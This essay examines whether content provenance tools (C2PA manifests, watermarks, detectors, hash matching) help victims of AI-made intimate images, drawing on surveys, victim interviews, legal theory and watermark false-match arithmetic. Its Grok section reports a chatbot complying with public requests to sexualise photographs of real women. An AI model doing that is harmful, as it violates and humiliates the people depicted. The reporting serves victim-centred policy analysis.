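# Whether content provenance helps victims of synthetic intimate images already in circulation

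## Synthetic intimate images and what victims need once one is posted

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual picture or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with software without that person's consent. Newspapers usually call it deepfake pornography. It is one kind of non-consensual intimate image (NCII), a term for any intimate image made or shared without the consent of the person in it, including a private photograph leaked by a former partner. The wider term "image-based sexual abuse" also covers threats to share such images. Researchers have moved away from the older term "revenge porn" because, as Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, it takes the perpetrator's perspective and does not convey the lack of consent.

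Several technologies might help the people in these images. Some record where a picture came from, some estimate whether it is fake, and some find copies of it. A tool can work without helping the victim, since even conclusive proof that a picture is fake may leave the woman in it no better off.

### How one photograph becomes a fake

Deepfakes are named after a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted videos in which the faces of famous women replaced those of pornographic performers. Face-swapping continues, but nudify tools are now more common. A user uploads an ordinary photograph of a person to a website, and the software turns it into a fake nude or sexual image. It uses an image model trained on enormous collections of pictures from the web, including pornography, so it can generate both clothed and naked bodies. The software keeps the person's face, and often the pose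 and background, and replaces the clothes with a generated body. Her acquaintances will recognise her face, even though the generated body reveals nothing about her real one.

Henry (2026), in *AI Tech Abuse*, distinguishes systems that manipulate an existing photo or video from those that generate a wholly new sexual image from a text description or reference pictures. People can also adapt a freely downloadable model to reproduce one person's likeness from a few photographs. *Mapping the Burden*, by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, cites a count of nearly 35,000 such adapted models publicly available, 96% of them aimed at women. Who runs the model matters for any scheme that relies on marking images when they are made. The operator of a commercial website could add a mark, but when people run a model on their own computers, only they decide whether to mark the images.

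Making these images takes no skill and little money. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation based in London, counted 181 websites that let users upload pictures of real people and get sexual images back. Its report *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) puts their combined traffic at more than 40 million unique visitors a month. That total probably includes people more than once if they used several sites, but it excludes sites that ordinary search engines don't turn up. Most of the sites give away a few images and then charge, in some cases as little as a dollar a picture. A quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites came through unpaid search results.

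### Who is targeted, and where the images go

AI-generated intimate imagery overwhelmingly targets women and girls, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which mentions schools where pupils had used nudify apps on classmates, most of them girls. The people behind these images often know the victim. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected about 110,000 posts from the winter of 2025 to 2026 and found users asking strangers to undress their sisters, cousins, girlfriends and former girlfriends. One wanted pictures of a teacher to get her fired. This fits what is known of image-based sexual abuse in general. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how investigators handle such cases, reports that current and former partners commit it most often, though friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers do too.

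The image can then spread in several ways. The institute's researchers found people discussing, requesting and distributing such images on more than 30 platforms, none of them dominant. On the message board 4chan, users post a woman's photograph and others reply with the fake, all in public view. On X, people request fakes in replies to pictures that women posted themselves, where the women would see the requests. Two public channels on the messaging service Telegram had about 74,000 members each. Harlan and colleagues argue that most NCII spreads through large public platforms, whose recommendation systems can push it further. Some sites and forums are also devoted to the material, although one of the best-known forums closed in May 2025.

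The institute's tools could index only public posts, so WhatsApp conversations, Discord servers and closed Facebook groups barely appear in its data. Other evidence suggests that a good deal of sharing happens there. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, runs a service for under-18s called Report Remove with the children's helpline Childline. The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* states that children often tell the charity's analysts their images are already circulating on messaging apps. In 2025, 21% of the service's reports involved faked imagery.

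### How common it is

No one has a firm figure for the share of adults who are victims of synthetic intimate images. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) review the published surveys and give a range of roughly 1.8% to 14.1%, but they warn that differences in method make the studies hard to compare.

The differences are easiest to see in two surveys that share an author, Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne. In one, Umbach and colleagues questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023, and 2.2% reported being victims (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 2.6%). To reach that figure, they asked people who had experienced digitally altered images whether the material was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. A still photograph altered with a nudify tool would not have counted, and stills are what the cheap tools produce.

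RMIT University led the newer survey, which covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% had suffered at least one form of the abuse since turning 18, meaning that someone had made, shared or threatened to release such images of them. In Australia the figure was 7.7%, compared with 3.7% in the 2023 survey. Some of that rise is surely real, given how the tools have spread, but some must come from the newer survey's broader definition, and the two surveys don't show how much comes from each.

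Small errors also appear when figures are repeated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says 2.2% of people have had intimate images of them generated, but in Umbach and colleagues' survey only 1.2% of respondents reported that someone had created a deepfake video of them. The rest of the 2.2% reported that someone had shared such material or threatened to. The range in Flynn and colleagues' review starts at 1.8%, which in the same survey is the share of respondents who admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such material. If the review took its figure from that survey, the range for victims should start at 2.2%.

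Estimates for young people vary far more. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, in which 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 reported being victims. In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), 36.3% of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported that someone had created such images of them without their consent, and 33.2% that someone had shared them. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that at least one in 25 of almost 2,000 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia had experienced AI-related sexual victimisation online before 18 or had a close friend who had. ICMEC Australia, the charity that supported the work, describes the sample as nationally representative in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and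 help seeking* (2026).

Differences between the countries seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. Steel drew on a commercial panel that rewards its members, filled quotas to match the population, and required a parent's consent. Of 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, 967 agreed. Families who agree to a survey about AI nudes may not be typical, and more than half of the teenagers who took part said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves, so 36% shouldn't be read as a national rate. On the other hand, all the surveys share a limit that lowers their figures, because people can report only the images they know about.

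Some surveys also find more victims among men and boys than among women and girls. In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported the abuse, and in the Australian youth study, boys were more likely than girls to be targets when AI was involved. These results may still be consistent with what researchers see on public forums, because surveys also count threats, which leave no public trace. In the IWF's records, boys made 98% of the Report Remove reports that involved sexual extortion, in which an offender demands money under threat of exposure. Some offenders now fake an intimate picture if the boy hasn't sent one. Women in the RMIT survey reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety.

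### The tools

Provenance is information about where a file came from, what made it and how it was changed. One way to carry it is a C2PA manifest, a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits attached to the file. The standard belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body, and apps show the record to users under the name Content Credentials. The signature makes tampering with the record detectable, but it does not stop anyone from deleting the record. A watermark is a signal in the pixels that software can read and people usually cannot see. In soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint lets a service find the manifest again after someone has stripped it from the file.

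A detector is a program that estimates from the image alone, without needing a mark, whether the image is synthetic. It can produce a false positive by flagging an authentic photograph, or a false negative by passing a fake.

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image. The code stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. In hash matching, a platform compares the code of each upload with a list of codes from known images, and blocks or reviews the matches. This works whether or not the image is fake. A label is a notice telling viewers that an image is fake or AI-generated. Someone has to decide to add it, based on a mark, a detector's score or the victim's word.

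### What a victim may want

A victim's most urgent need may be for the image to stop spreading. Harlan and colleagues, who worked through the reporting systems of seven large platforms, name swift removal as survivors' first priority. Supporters of hash matching say it serves this aim. Victims can also file removal requests, which US law has required platforms to act on within 48 hours since May 2026. Provenance helps less, because the reason to take such an image down is that its subject did not consent, and no watermark records that. Much synthetic sexual imagery is lawful and much nonconsensual intimate imagery is authentic, so whether an image is synthetic does not determine whether it should come down.

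She may also want people to believe that the image is fake. Manifests, watermarks, detectors and labels are meant to provide stronger evidence of this than her own denial. But being believed can mean more than that. Gemma Stevens, a criminologist quoted in RMIT University's *Without centring victim-survivors, image-based abuse laws fall short* (2026), reports that victims of image-based abuse want others to believe them and then act by removing the images, apologising and punishing the perpetrator. An "AI-generated" label would support her claim that the image is fake, but it would do none of those things.

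The more ambitious claims for provenance concern holding the maker responsible. A surviving mark might identify the tool that produced the image, and the tool's operator might have records that lead to a user account. If the maker is a former partner or a classmate, the victim may already have a name and lack only proof, but if the maker is a stranger abroad, an account name may not help. In either case, the mark is only a starting point, and someone must be willing to investigate.

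Victims also need control, which is harder to define. Harlan and colleagues argue that clumsy reporting systems repeat the loss of control that victims suffered when someone made and shared the images. The IWF presents Report Remove as a way to give some of that control back. A child submits the picture without giving a name, analysts turn it into a hash if it is illegal, and member companies use the hash to block new uploads. More than 4,000 young people have used the service since June 2021. The IWF's impression that they feel more in control afterward is plausible, but it offers no measurement of this.

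### The chain that provenance depends on

Provenance can help someone whose image is already online only if five conditions hold in turn. The image must carry a mark, the mark must survive whatever happens to the file as it spreads, someone must check for the mark, viewers must see and accept the result, and their acceptance must change what happens to the victim.

If *p*₁ is the chance that the image carries a mark, *p*₂ the chance that the mark survives given that it was there, and so on down the line, the chance that the whole thing works is the product

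*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time. The product is then about 0.33, and it falls to about 0.03 if each succeeds half the time. If any step always fails, the product is zero, and a nudify site, whose trade is abuse, has little reason to add a mark in the first place. Some aims don't need all five steps. An investigator can read a watermark that viewers never see, and hash matching needs no marks. But provenance can clear a victim's name only if every step succeeds, and a failure at any step may leave the victim worse off than having no provenance system if viewers take the missing mark as a sign that the picture is genuine.

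The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected posts from forum users, one of whom wanted to post a fake nude of a woman in her own group chat when the user thought she was least able to cope. For provenance to protect her, the tool that made the picture would have to mark it, and the mark would have to survive the chat app's compression. One of her friends would have to think to check for it and know how, and the others would have to believe the result. Even then, she would know that they had all seen the picture.

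## Which harms depend on the image being believed

Suppose a fake intimate image of a woman is shared in a group chat, and everyone there knows from the start that it is fake. None of her friends would wonder when she had posed for it, and nobody would send it to her employer believing it was real. Proof that an image is fake can undo only the harm caused by people believing it, so how much the proof helps a victim depends on how much of her suffering that belief caused.

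Some harms happen only if someone believes the image is real. An employer may turn a woman down because of it, a relative may suspect her of making pornography, or a stranger may conclude that she is sexually available. Good evidence that the image is fake might correct them. But she can feel violated when someone uses her face for sexual purposes, or humiliated when others see the result, even if everyone knows the image is fake. Threats are harder to classify. If a man threatens to send a fake to a woman's parents, she may be frightened partly because she expects them to believe it, and she might be less frightened if she could prove that it was fake.

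### What victims in Australia described

The most detailed evidence comes from Australia, where Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 adults over Zoom in June 2024. Fifteen were victims, meaning that someone had made or shared a fake sexual image of them, or threatened to. The other ten had done one of these things to somebody else. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), the first paper from these interviews, reports that a recruitment company wrote to people on its database and 33 said they qualified. Eleven of the 15 victims were women, and the victims were aged 18 to 49. The interviews averaged 48 minutes. The researchers sorted the transcripts into themes and compared them with published work on victims of authentic intimate images. They gave all participants pseudonyms.

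Much of what the victims feared depended on other people believing the images. Kim lived in a small town and worked with children in a youth programme, and she worried that someone would report her as unfit for the job. Her mother had already started getting messages. Ashanti, who was expecting a background check from an employer, wondered how she would explain such a picture to anyone in the corporate world. She had also seen her existing followers try to sign up to a fake account in her name, and she feared that men who believed the images were real might come after her in person. Most of the damage to work in these accounts was expected rather than actual, but expecting it changed how the women lived.

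Other harms would remain even if every viewer knew the images were synthetic. Poppy felt violated and exposed. Stella drank heavily and came to feel partly to blame for what the man had done. She now sends photographs privately to people she trusts. Paige became wary of partners who wanted a picture of her. Kim, who had stopped using social media, also received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother.

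The fear that an image will resurface depends only partly on the image being believed. Ashanti imagined someone finding the picture in twenty years and using it against her, and a lasting record of its origin might help her then. But she also wanted to know that the image was completely gone, and nobody could promise her that. Kim found that not knowing where an image had gone hurt as much as the image itself.

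### The burden of proving that an image is fake

Flynn and colleagues found one harm that victims of authentic images do not face in the same way. The victims they interviewed felt it was up to them to prove the pictures were fake, which they found exhausting. Stella dreaded explaining herself to a male police officer and asked, "How do I prove that's not me?" Zara expected it to come down to her word against someone else's. Emilia found it emotionally hard to sort the matter out because no one else knew the photo was fake.

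The perpetrator in Stella's case sent her the images, insisted that they showed her, and added that no one else would be able to tell. Flynn and colleagues call this gaslighting, a form of manipulation that makes people doubt their own judgement. Stella knew that the body was not hers, but he had a hold over her because she could not convince anyone else. A reliable way of proving the images fake would probably have weakened that hold.

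Taylor's is the clearest case of a viewer mistaking fake images for real ones. Someone had put fake sexual images of her on a page in her name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell subscriptions to their own pictures and videos, many of them sexual. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". This is the strongest evidence in the interviews that proof of fakery could help a victim, because a man with some power over her job had believed the page was real.

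It is less clear that a watermark would have helped Taylor much. Her manager's reply sounds as if he accepted her denial, though she doesn't say so. He had also been wrong about who ran the page. A watermark could have shown that software made the pictures, but not that she had no part in the business, because people can sell AI-made pictures of themselves. OnlyFans' account records would have been better evidence of that. Whatever she proved, her manager had still been following a page of sexual pictures that appeared to show her.

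A sample of fifteen people recruited through a company's database cannot show how common these harms are, and Flynn and colleagues warn against reading their findings that way or as evidence of cause and effect. They interviewed each person only once, so they could not track how the harm changed. People who suffered most may have declined to take part. The researchers also interviewed no victims of authentic images, so their view that the burden of proof is unique to fakes relies on comparison with other people's studies.

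None of the victims quoted had technical proof to offer, so the interviews show what it is like to lack it, but not what would have happened if they had produced it. Flynn and colleagues list content authentication among the responses that might help, but they did not test it. Some experiments they cite suggest that people keep relying on a deepfake even after learning that it is one. If technical proof becomes available, people may also come to expect victims to supply it.

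### The Grok images

In the Australian interviews, nearly every image was one that an outsider might have believed. At the start of 2026, images that viewers could see were fake appeared on a vast scale on the social network X, and that case helps show what harm remains when viewers know an image is fake.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can be used on X by naming it in a public reply. According to The Independent, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that could alter photographs of real people. Users began replying to women's pictures with instructions to put them in a bikini or something smaller, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), reporters counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes on 2 January. They found at least 21 cases in which Grok did everything the user asked.

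Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, separately examined a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images it attributed to Grok over 11 days. It estimated that more than three million were sexualised, almost 25,000 of which included children. X limited the image feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people five days later. In November 2026 two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

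The restrictions did not end the practice. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) created ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They gathered about two million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041. They used Qwen3.5, an AI model that can read both text and images, to check whether a user had requested a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had supplied one. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. One person then checked each of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

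In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without them the share falls to 2.94%. Consent remains uncertain either way, since a user may write about a friend who agreed, or pose as the woman in the photograph. Most requests were for small changes, such as opening a shirt, shortening a dress or swapping an outfit for a bunny suit, and many conversations combined several. About 86% of the conversations targeted one person. The model classed 81% of the people targeted as feminine-looking and 23% as private individuals, but the second figure is unreliable because the model's labels for people's public roles matched the human check only 52% of the time.

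The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of them. The difference between the 3% in this study and the watchdog's estimate that roughly two thirds of images were sexualised cannot be credited to X's restrictions, because the two used different definitions. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions, so they cannot say whether the rate rose or fell.

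For the question of belief, the setting matters more than the rate. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for the image, so in every confirmed case, anyone reading the thread could see both the request to undress a woman and the picture Grok made in response. Few watermarks or signed records could have made the origin plainer. Within the thread, most of what provenance depends on was already in place, because readers did not need a surviving mark or a tool to check it.

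### What the women targeted said

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw users asking Grok to strip her to a bikini, and assumed it would refuse. Grok complied, and when she protested, other users asked for more explicit pictures. She told Reuters that she wanted to hide from everyone and felt "shame for a body that is not even mine". She felt this shame even though she, and anyone who had seen the requests, could tell that the body was generated.

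Samantha Smith, who was in the same position, told the BBC that she had not been the one undressed in the pictures, but "it looked like me and it felt like me". Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) quotes her as saying that it was as violating as if someone had posted a real picture of her nude or in a bikini. Daisy Dixon, a philosopher at Cardiff University, had posted photographs of herself in gym gear and in a bikini, so her complaint cannot have been only about how much skin was showing. She describes her digital body as hijacked in AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026). One user had Grok show her heavily pregnant, with a wedding ring. She wanted to hide at first, and later felt rage.

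The most telling example comes from a lawsuit whose allegations no court has yet tested. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), a blog's summary of her complaint, users replied to a photo of her in a fur coat and hijab, and Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie and without the hijab. Other pictures showed a racial slur written on her forehead. No sensible viewer would think she had written the slur there, but those pictures could harm her without being believed. She also alleges that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

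Two women wrote about their own experiences. *X's AI bot must stop stripping women* (The Spectator, 2026) describes its author's disbelief, then anger, then a sinking feeling that the problem would not go away. In *Grok digitally undressed me on X*, the campaigner Jess Davies calls what happened to her deepfake sexual abuse.

A victim can also stay afraid after the thread ends. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated systems, opens its investigation *Click, Strip, Repeat* with a 31-year-old journalist in Rio called Julie. She may well be the woman Reuters interviewed, in which case both reports rest on the same testimony. When she steps into a lift full of men, she wonders whether they have seen the pictures and whether one of them made the images. Learning that they all knew the pictures were fake would be little comfort.

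These accounts are good evidence that a visible synthetic origin does not prevent serious harm. They do not show that the harm was as great as it would have been if people had believed the images. The women in them spoke to journalists, filed a lawsuit or wrote articles, which other women who shrugged the pictures off had less reason to do. Fontana and colleagues did not study victims' experiences or what happened to images once people copied them out of the thread. The disclosure was also temporary. Most of the requests that Reuters counted had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so someone who came across a saved copy a week later would have had no request to read.

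Treating the threads as labels is also a problem, because the request that revealed an image's origin was itself part of the abuse. It let the woman read what strangers wanted to do to her. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, told AFP that public posting carries a higher risk of direct harassment than private nudify apps do. A sober notice under a picture might do less harm than a mocking request, but nobody has compared the two among the women Grok's users targeted.

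Some of the harm reached women who were not depicted. In a comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), experts argue that the constant possibility of such images discourages women from taking part online, much as the threat of sexual violence limits people who have never suffered it. This harm requires no particular image, so there is no image to watermark. It could still depend partly on belief, if women stay away because they fear that others would be fooled.

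### Deception or the use of the image

These questions rest on a dispute about why it is wrong to make and share these images. If the wrong is deceiving people, a clearly labelled fake is much less wrong, and provenance is close to a remedy. But a label does nothing to address the wrong if it lies in what someone has done with the woman's likeness.

Ullrich (2022) argues in *Is This Video Real?* that deepfakes threaten privacy, democracy and reputations because they deceive viewers. He proposes a claim for false association under the Lanham Act, the American federal trademark statute. Such a claim concerns misleading people about someone's connection with goods or services. It fits Taylor's situation well, since a page selling access to sexual pictures presented her as the seller. It would help Poppy much less, because her distress was about the existence and sharing of the images.

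A defender of the deception view could reply that Poppy and the others suffered because they expected people to be deceived. The interviews can't settle this, since the same women faced both the violation and the prospect of disbelief. The Grok testimony is stronger evidence against the reply, because the images were publicly known to be fake from the beginning. The ten perpetrators' accounts also count against it. Those whom Flynn and colleagues quote describe fooling around with an easy tool, or a joke among friends, and none mentions wanting to convince anyone that the picture was real. If deception were the core of the wrong, it would be odd for so many perpetrators to have no interest in deceiving.

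Sobel (2026) notes in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* that American legislators wrote deepfake statutes as bans on "digital forgeries" or on false images that people could not distinguish from authentic ones. But the typical law also covers pictures that a reasonable observer would easily recognise as artificial. Jacob Noti-Victor, reviewing an earlier version of the article for Jotwell, points out that a distributor therefore usually cannot escape these laws by adding a disclaimer. A disclaimer generally does work as a defence in defamation, which punishes false statements of fact. Sobel infers that legislators were really forbidding a kind of outrageous depiction rather than falsehood, and he thinks they were right to, because the harm arises whether or not the image is true.

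Sobel supports this with a distinction from semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning. A photograph is an index, a sign that an actual event helped to produce, like a footprint. A drawing is an icon, which only resembles its subject. Sobel classes deepfakes with drawings because they depict events that never took place, even though they look like records. The usual reasons for controlling records of someone's private life therefore do not automatically apply to them. In his account, the law is punishing an especially offensive appropriation of a person's likeness.

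American courts generally refuse to punish people for written sexual fantasies about real individuals, however disturbing, and Sobel's argument makes it hard to say why a fake that fools nobody should be treated differently. Noti-Victor suggests that visual realism might be the reason, since courts seem to have accepted bans on child abuse images made by altering pictures of real children. Sobel offers no doctrinal solution, but says that legislators who want to ban these fakes should openly defend the bans as limits on expression, and that courts will have to decide how far such limits can go.

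Sobel's account fits the cases of the women Grok's users targeted well, and it fits the slur on Al-Khatahtbeh's forehead best. It fits the Australian interviews less neatly. Sobel argues persuasively that there is harm whether or not an image is true, but the amount of harm can still depend on who believes it. Taylor had to correct her manager, which she would not have had to do if the image had been an obvious cartoon. A deepfake may be an icon, but someone who sees one without knowing its history may well take it for an index. Stella's perpetrator relied on that confusion when he told her that nobody else would know.

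Feminist writers on image-based abuse reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) calls the wrong "visual coercion", the use of images to force a sexual role on a woman and assert power over her. She holds that non-consent matters more than deception and cites several philosophers who agree. Her main example is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who was targeted with a fabricated pornographic video in 2018. Mahr writes that few people believed the video, yet it set off a wave of sexual abuse and rape threats.

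The example is strong, but nobody counted how many viewers believed the video. Ayyub said she could tell the body was not hers, but that doesn't show that viewers could. Some of the people who sent threats may have believed the video, and others may not have cared. The Australian interviews also complicate the idea of coercion. The term fits Stella's perpetrator and the people who threatened Kim, but John, one of the ten perpetrators, said he and his friends had not cared about the woman's side because they assumed the images would never get back to her. People who expect a woman never to learn of an image can hardly be using it to coerce her. Mahr could answer that John's ease in treating a woman this way is itself an exercise of power. That may be so, but it makes coercion a broader term than it first appears.

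Clare McGlynn, a British law professor quoted in Marie Claire, supports this argument, saying that the harm is the same whether or not someone has altered the image. Flynn and colleagues found much the same harms that other researchers report for authentic images, but they also found a burden of proof that seems to come with fakes, which suggests the argument needs a slight amendment.

### Privacy without truth

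Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, argues that distributing a fake intimate image invades the privacy of the person depicted, even though the image discloses nothing true about her. He reasons that if a topic is private, so is every claim about it. He compares the topic to a gene and the claims to its alleles, the different forms the gene can take. A person's naked body is the gene, and any picture that purports to show it is an allele, whether or not it matches the real body.

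Keren-Paz's practical argument bears directly on provenance. If the law gave victims a privacy claim for true images and a defamation claim for false ones, a woman would have to argue in public about whether the body in the picture was hers, which she wants to keep to herself. He would let her prove that the image is false if she wishes, but would not make a remedy depend on it. In the interviews, Stella's reluctance to explain herself to a male officer supports his concern, while Taylor, who told her manager outright that the page was fake, is the kind of victim who would want the option of proving it.

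Keren-Paz also argues, more tentatively, for liability even when viewers know the image is fake. He quotes Melville Nimmer, an American legal scholar who wrote in 1968 that a young woman would be no less offended to find her face on someone else's nude body than to find a nude photograph of herself. Samantha Smith drew nearly the same comparison. Keren-Paz also cites psychological findings that denying an accusation can damage a person about as much as making it. If this also held for images, labels would be less useful to victims.

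One of Keren-Paz's own examples weakens the case a little. In 2015 a leaflet for a rock concert in Israel showed the politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed, in a picture unlikely to be mistaken for a photograph. He regards it as sexist and harmful, with good reason. But her career did not visibly suffer, and her spokesperson dismissed the picture with a joke about the publishers' mental health. Keren-Paz admits that this is a hard example, that a falsehood everyone recognises presumably has less power to harm, and that punishing such images could become a form of censorship.

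Grok's milder pictures test his theory in a different way. A bikini picture does not obviously reveal anything private about Dixon, who had posted one herself, and her word "hijacked" is closer to Sobel's appropriation than to a breach of privacy. For Al-Khatahtbeh, who covers her hair in public, a picture without the hijab intrudes on something she had deliberately kept from view. Any account of privacy has to let the person depicted decide much of what counts as intimate, and software cannot determine what she would decide from the pixels alone.

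Keren-Paz and Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, also disagree about when the wrong begins. Keren-Paz would not hold a person liable for making a fake purely for their own use, although he sees a case for liability if the subject finds out. Madung thinks the deeper violation happens when the system generates the picture, before anyone else sees it. On that view, even a perfect label comes too late to prevent that violation.

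The choice between these theories has already affected how officials treat victims. Flynn and colleagues recount that, until the law changed in 2023, people defended leaving synthetic images out of the offences in England and Wales by arguing that fakes did less harm. Julie told AlgorithmWatch that when she went to the police in Rio, they acted as though she was overreacting because the photos were fake. Laura, a sex worker in Britain, found a fabricated picture of herself kissing a celebrity. The police told her that they could do little because AI had generated it, and that they could not know whether it was really her. A signed record showing that the pictures were synthetic would only have confirmed what the police in both cases already believed.

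## Marks added when an image is made, and the tools that add none

A mark added by the software that made an image could provide evidence of the image's origin, which matters most when the people around a victim doubt her. The software can attach a signed record to the file or hide a watermark in the pixels. Some generators now do both, but many of the tools people use for abuse probably do neither.

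### The signed record

A C2PA manifest starts as a set of statements, which the standard calls assertions. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from a standards body for the news industry, explains that the software that creates or edits an image writes them. Assertions can cover which tool made the image, when, what edits followed, and whether AI was used. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a page for software developers, lists OpenAI as the issuer, "gpt-image" as the model, and the time of creation to the second.

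The software then ties the statements to the file by computing a cryptographic hash of the image data and writing it into the manifest, a link the C2PA specification calls a hard binding. Unlike a perceptual hash, this hash changes completely if a single byte changes. The software then signs the manifest with a private key and encloses a certificate that identifies the key's holder. To verify the image later, a program recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, tests the signature and looks for the certificate on a list of trusted issuers. Verification fails if someone has altered the picture or the manifest. The program does not examine the picture for signs of AI.

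Under the current rules, only tools, not people, can sign a manifest, so a news publisher that wants its name on a picture adds a separate statement with a second certificate. For the same reason, the manifest on an AI-generated image normally identifies the company whose software made it, not the user. OpenAI states that its marks carry no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt. A victim who found such a record on a fake would learn which company to approach, but not who requested the image.

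The signature proves who made the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts describes the contents of a manifest as claims by whoever signed it. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), researchers attached manifests signed with their own research certificate to watermarked images. The checking site they used reported what the manifest stated and ignored the watermark, so the two could contradict each other without anyone noticing. The researchers propose reading both together, which would expose the conflict, since both kinds of checker already exist.

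Platforms differ in what they show viewers. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on images with a valid manifest, and users can open it to see who signed the image and how it was made. TikTok reads the manifest when someone uploads a file and adds an AI label if the manifest indicates AI use. On other platforms, viewers may see nothing and have to save the file and upload it to a checking site. By then the manifest may be gone, because IPTC describes it as removable by design.

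### The signal in the pixels

An invisible watermark hides a string of bits in an image. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tests image methods that carry between 32 and 1,024 bits. In most of them, a neural network takes a finished picture and the bits and produces a faint pattern, which the software adds to the pixels. A strength setting scales the pattern, and a stronger pattern makes the bits easier to read back but is more likely to show.

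Other methods build the mark into the generator. A company can put a fixed pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts, or retrain the last stage of the model so that every picture it makes carries the same mark. Users cannot avoid this kind of mark by skipping a step. But people who download a model can retrain it, and research is divided on whether that removes the mark, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute.

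A second network reads the watermark by giving each bit position a score, which the software rounds to 0 or 1. Many of these systems return a full string of bits for any image, including one that was never marked. Someone therefore has to decide how closely the string must match the expected one before the image counts as marked.

The usual rule is to declare a match when at least *k* of the *n* bits agree with the expected key. To set *k*, Kazempourradi and colleagues assume that an unmarked image produces bits like fair coin flips, each with an even chance of agreeing. Of the 2ⁿ possible strings, C(*n*, *i*) agree with the key in exactly *i* places, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of *n*. The chance of a false match is then

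*P* = (C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)) / 2ⁿ.

The threshold is the smallest *k* that keeps *P* at or below one in a million. With 32 bits there are about 4.3 billion possible strings. One matches the key exactly, 32 differ from it in one place and 496 differ in two, so if the rule tolerates two errors, 529 strings pass, a chance of about 1.2 in ten million. Tolerating a third error adds 4,960 strings and raises the chance to about 1.3 in a million, just over the limit. The threshold is therefore 30 matching bits.

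| Bits that must match, out of 32 | Strings that pass | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 31 | 33 | 1 in 130 million |
| 30 | 529 | 1 in 8.1 million |
| 29 | 5,489 | 1 in 780,000 |

Longer keys tolerate more damage. With 256 bits, a match in about 65% of positions meets the same limit. A 16-bit key can never meet it, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

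The limit applies to comparing a picture with one expected key. Suppose a company gave each of a million accounts its own 32-bit key and searched all of them to find out who had made a picture. At 1.2 in ten million per comparison, the chance that an unmarked picture would match somebody's account is about 12%. The company would need longer keys to accuse anyone safely.

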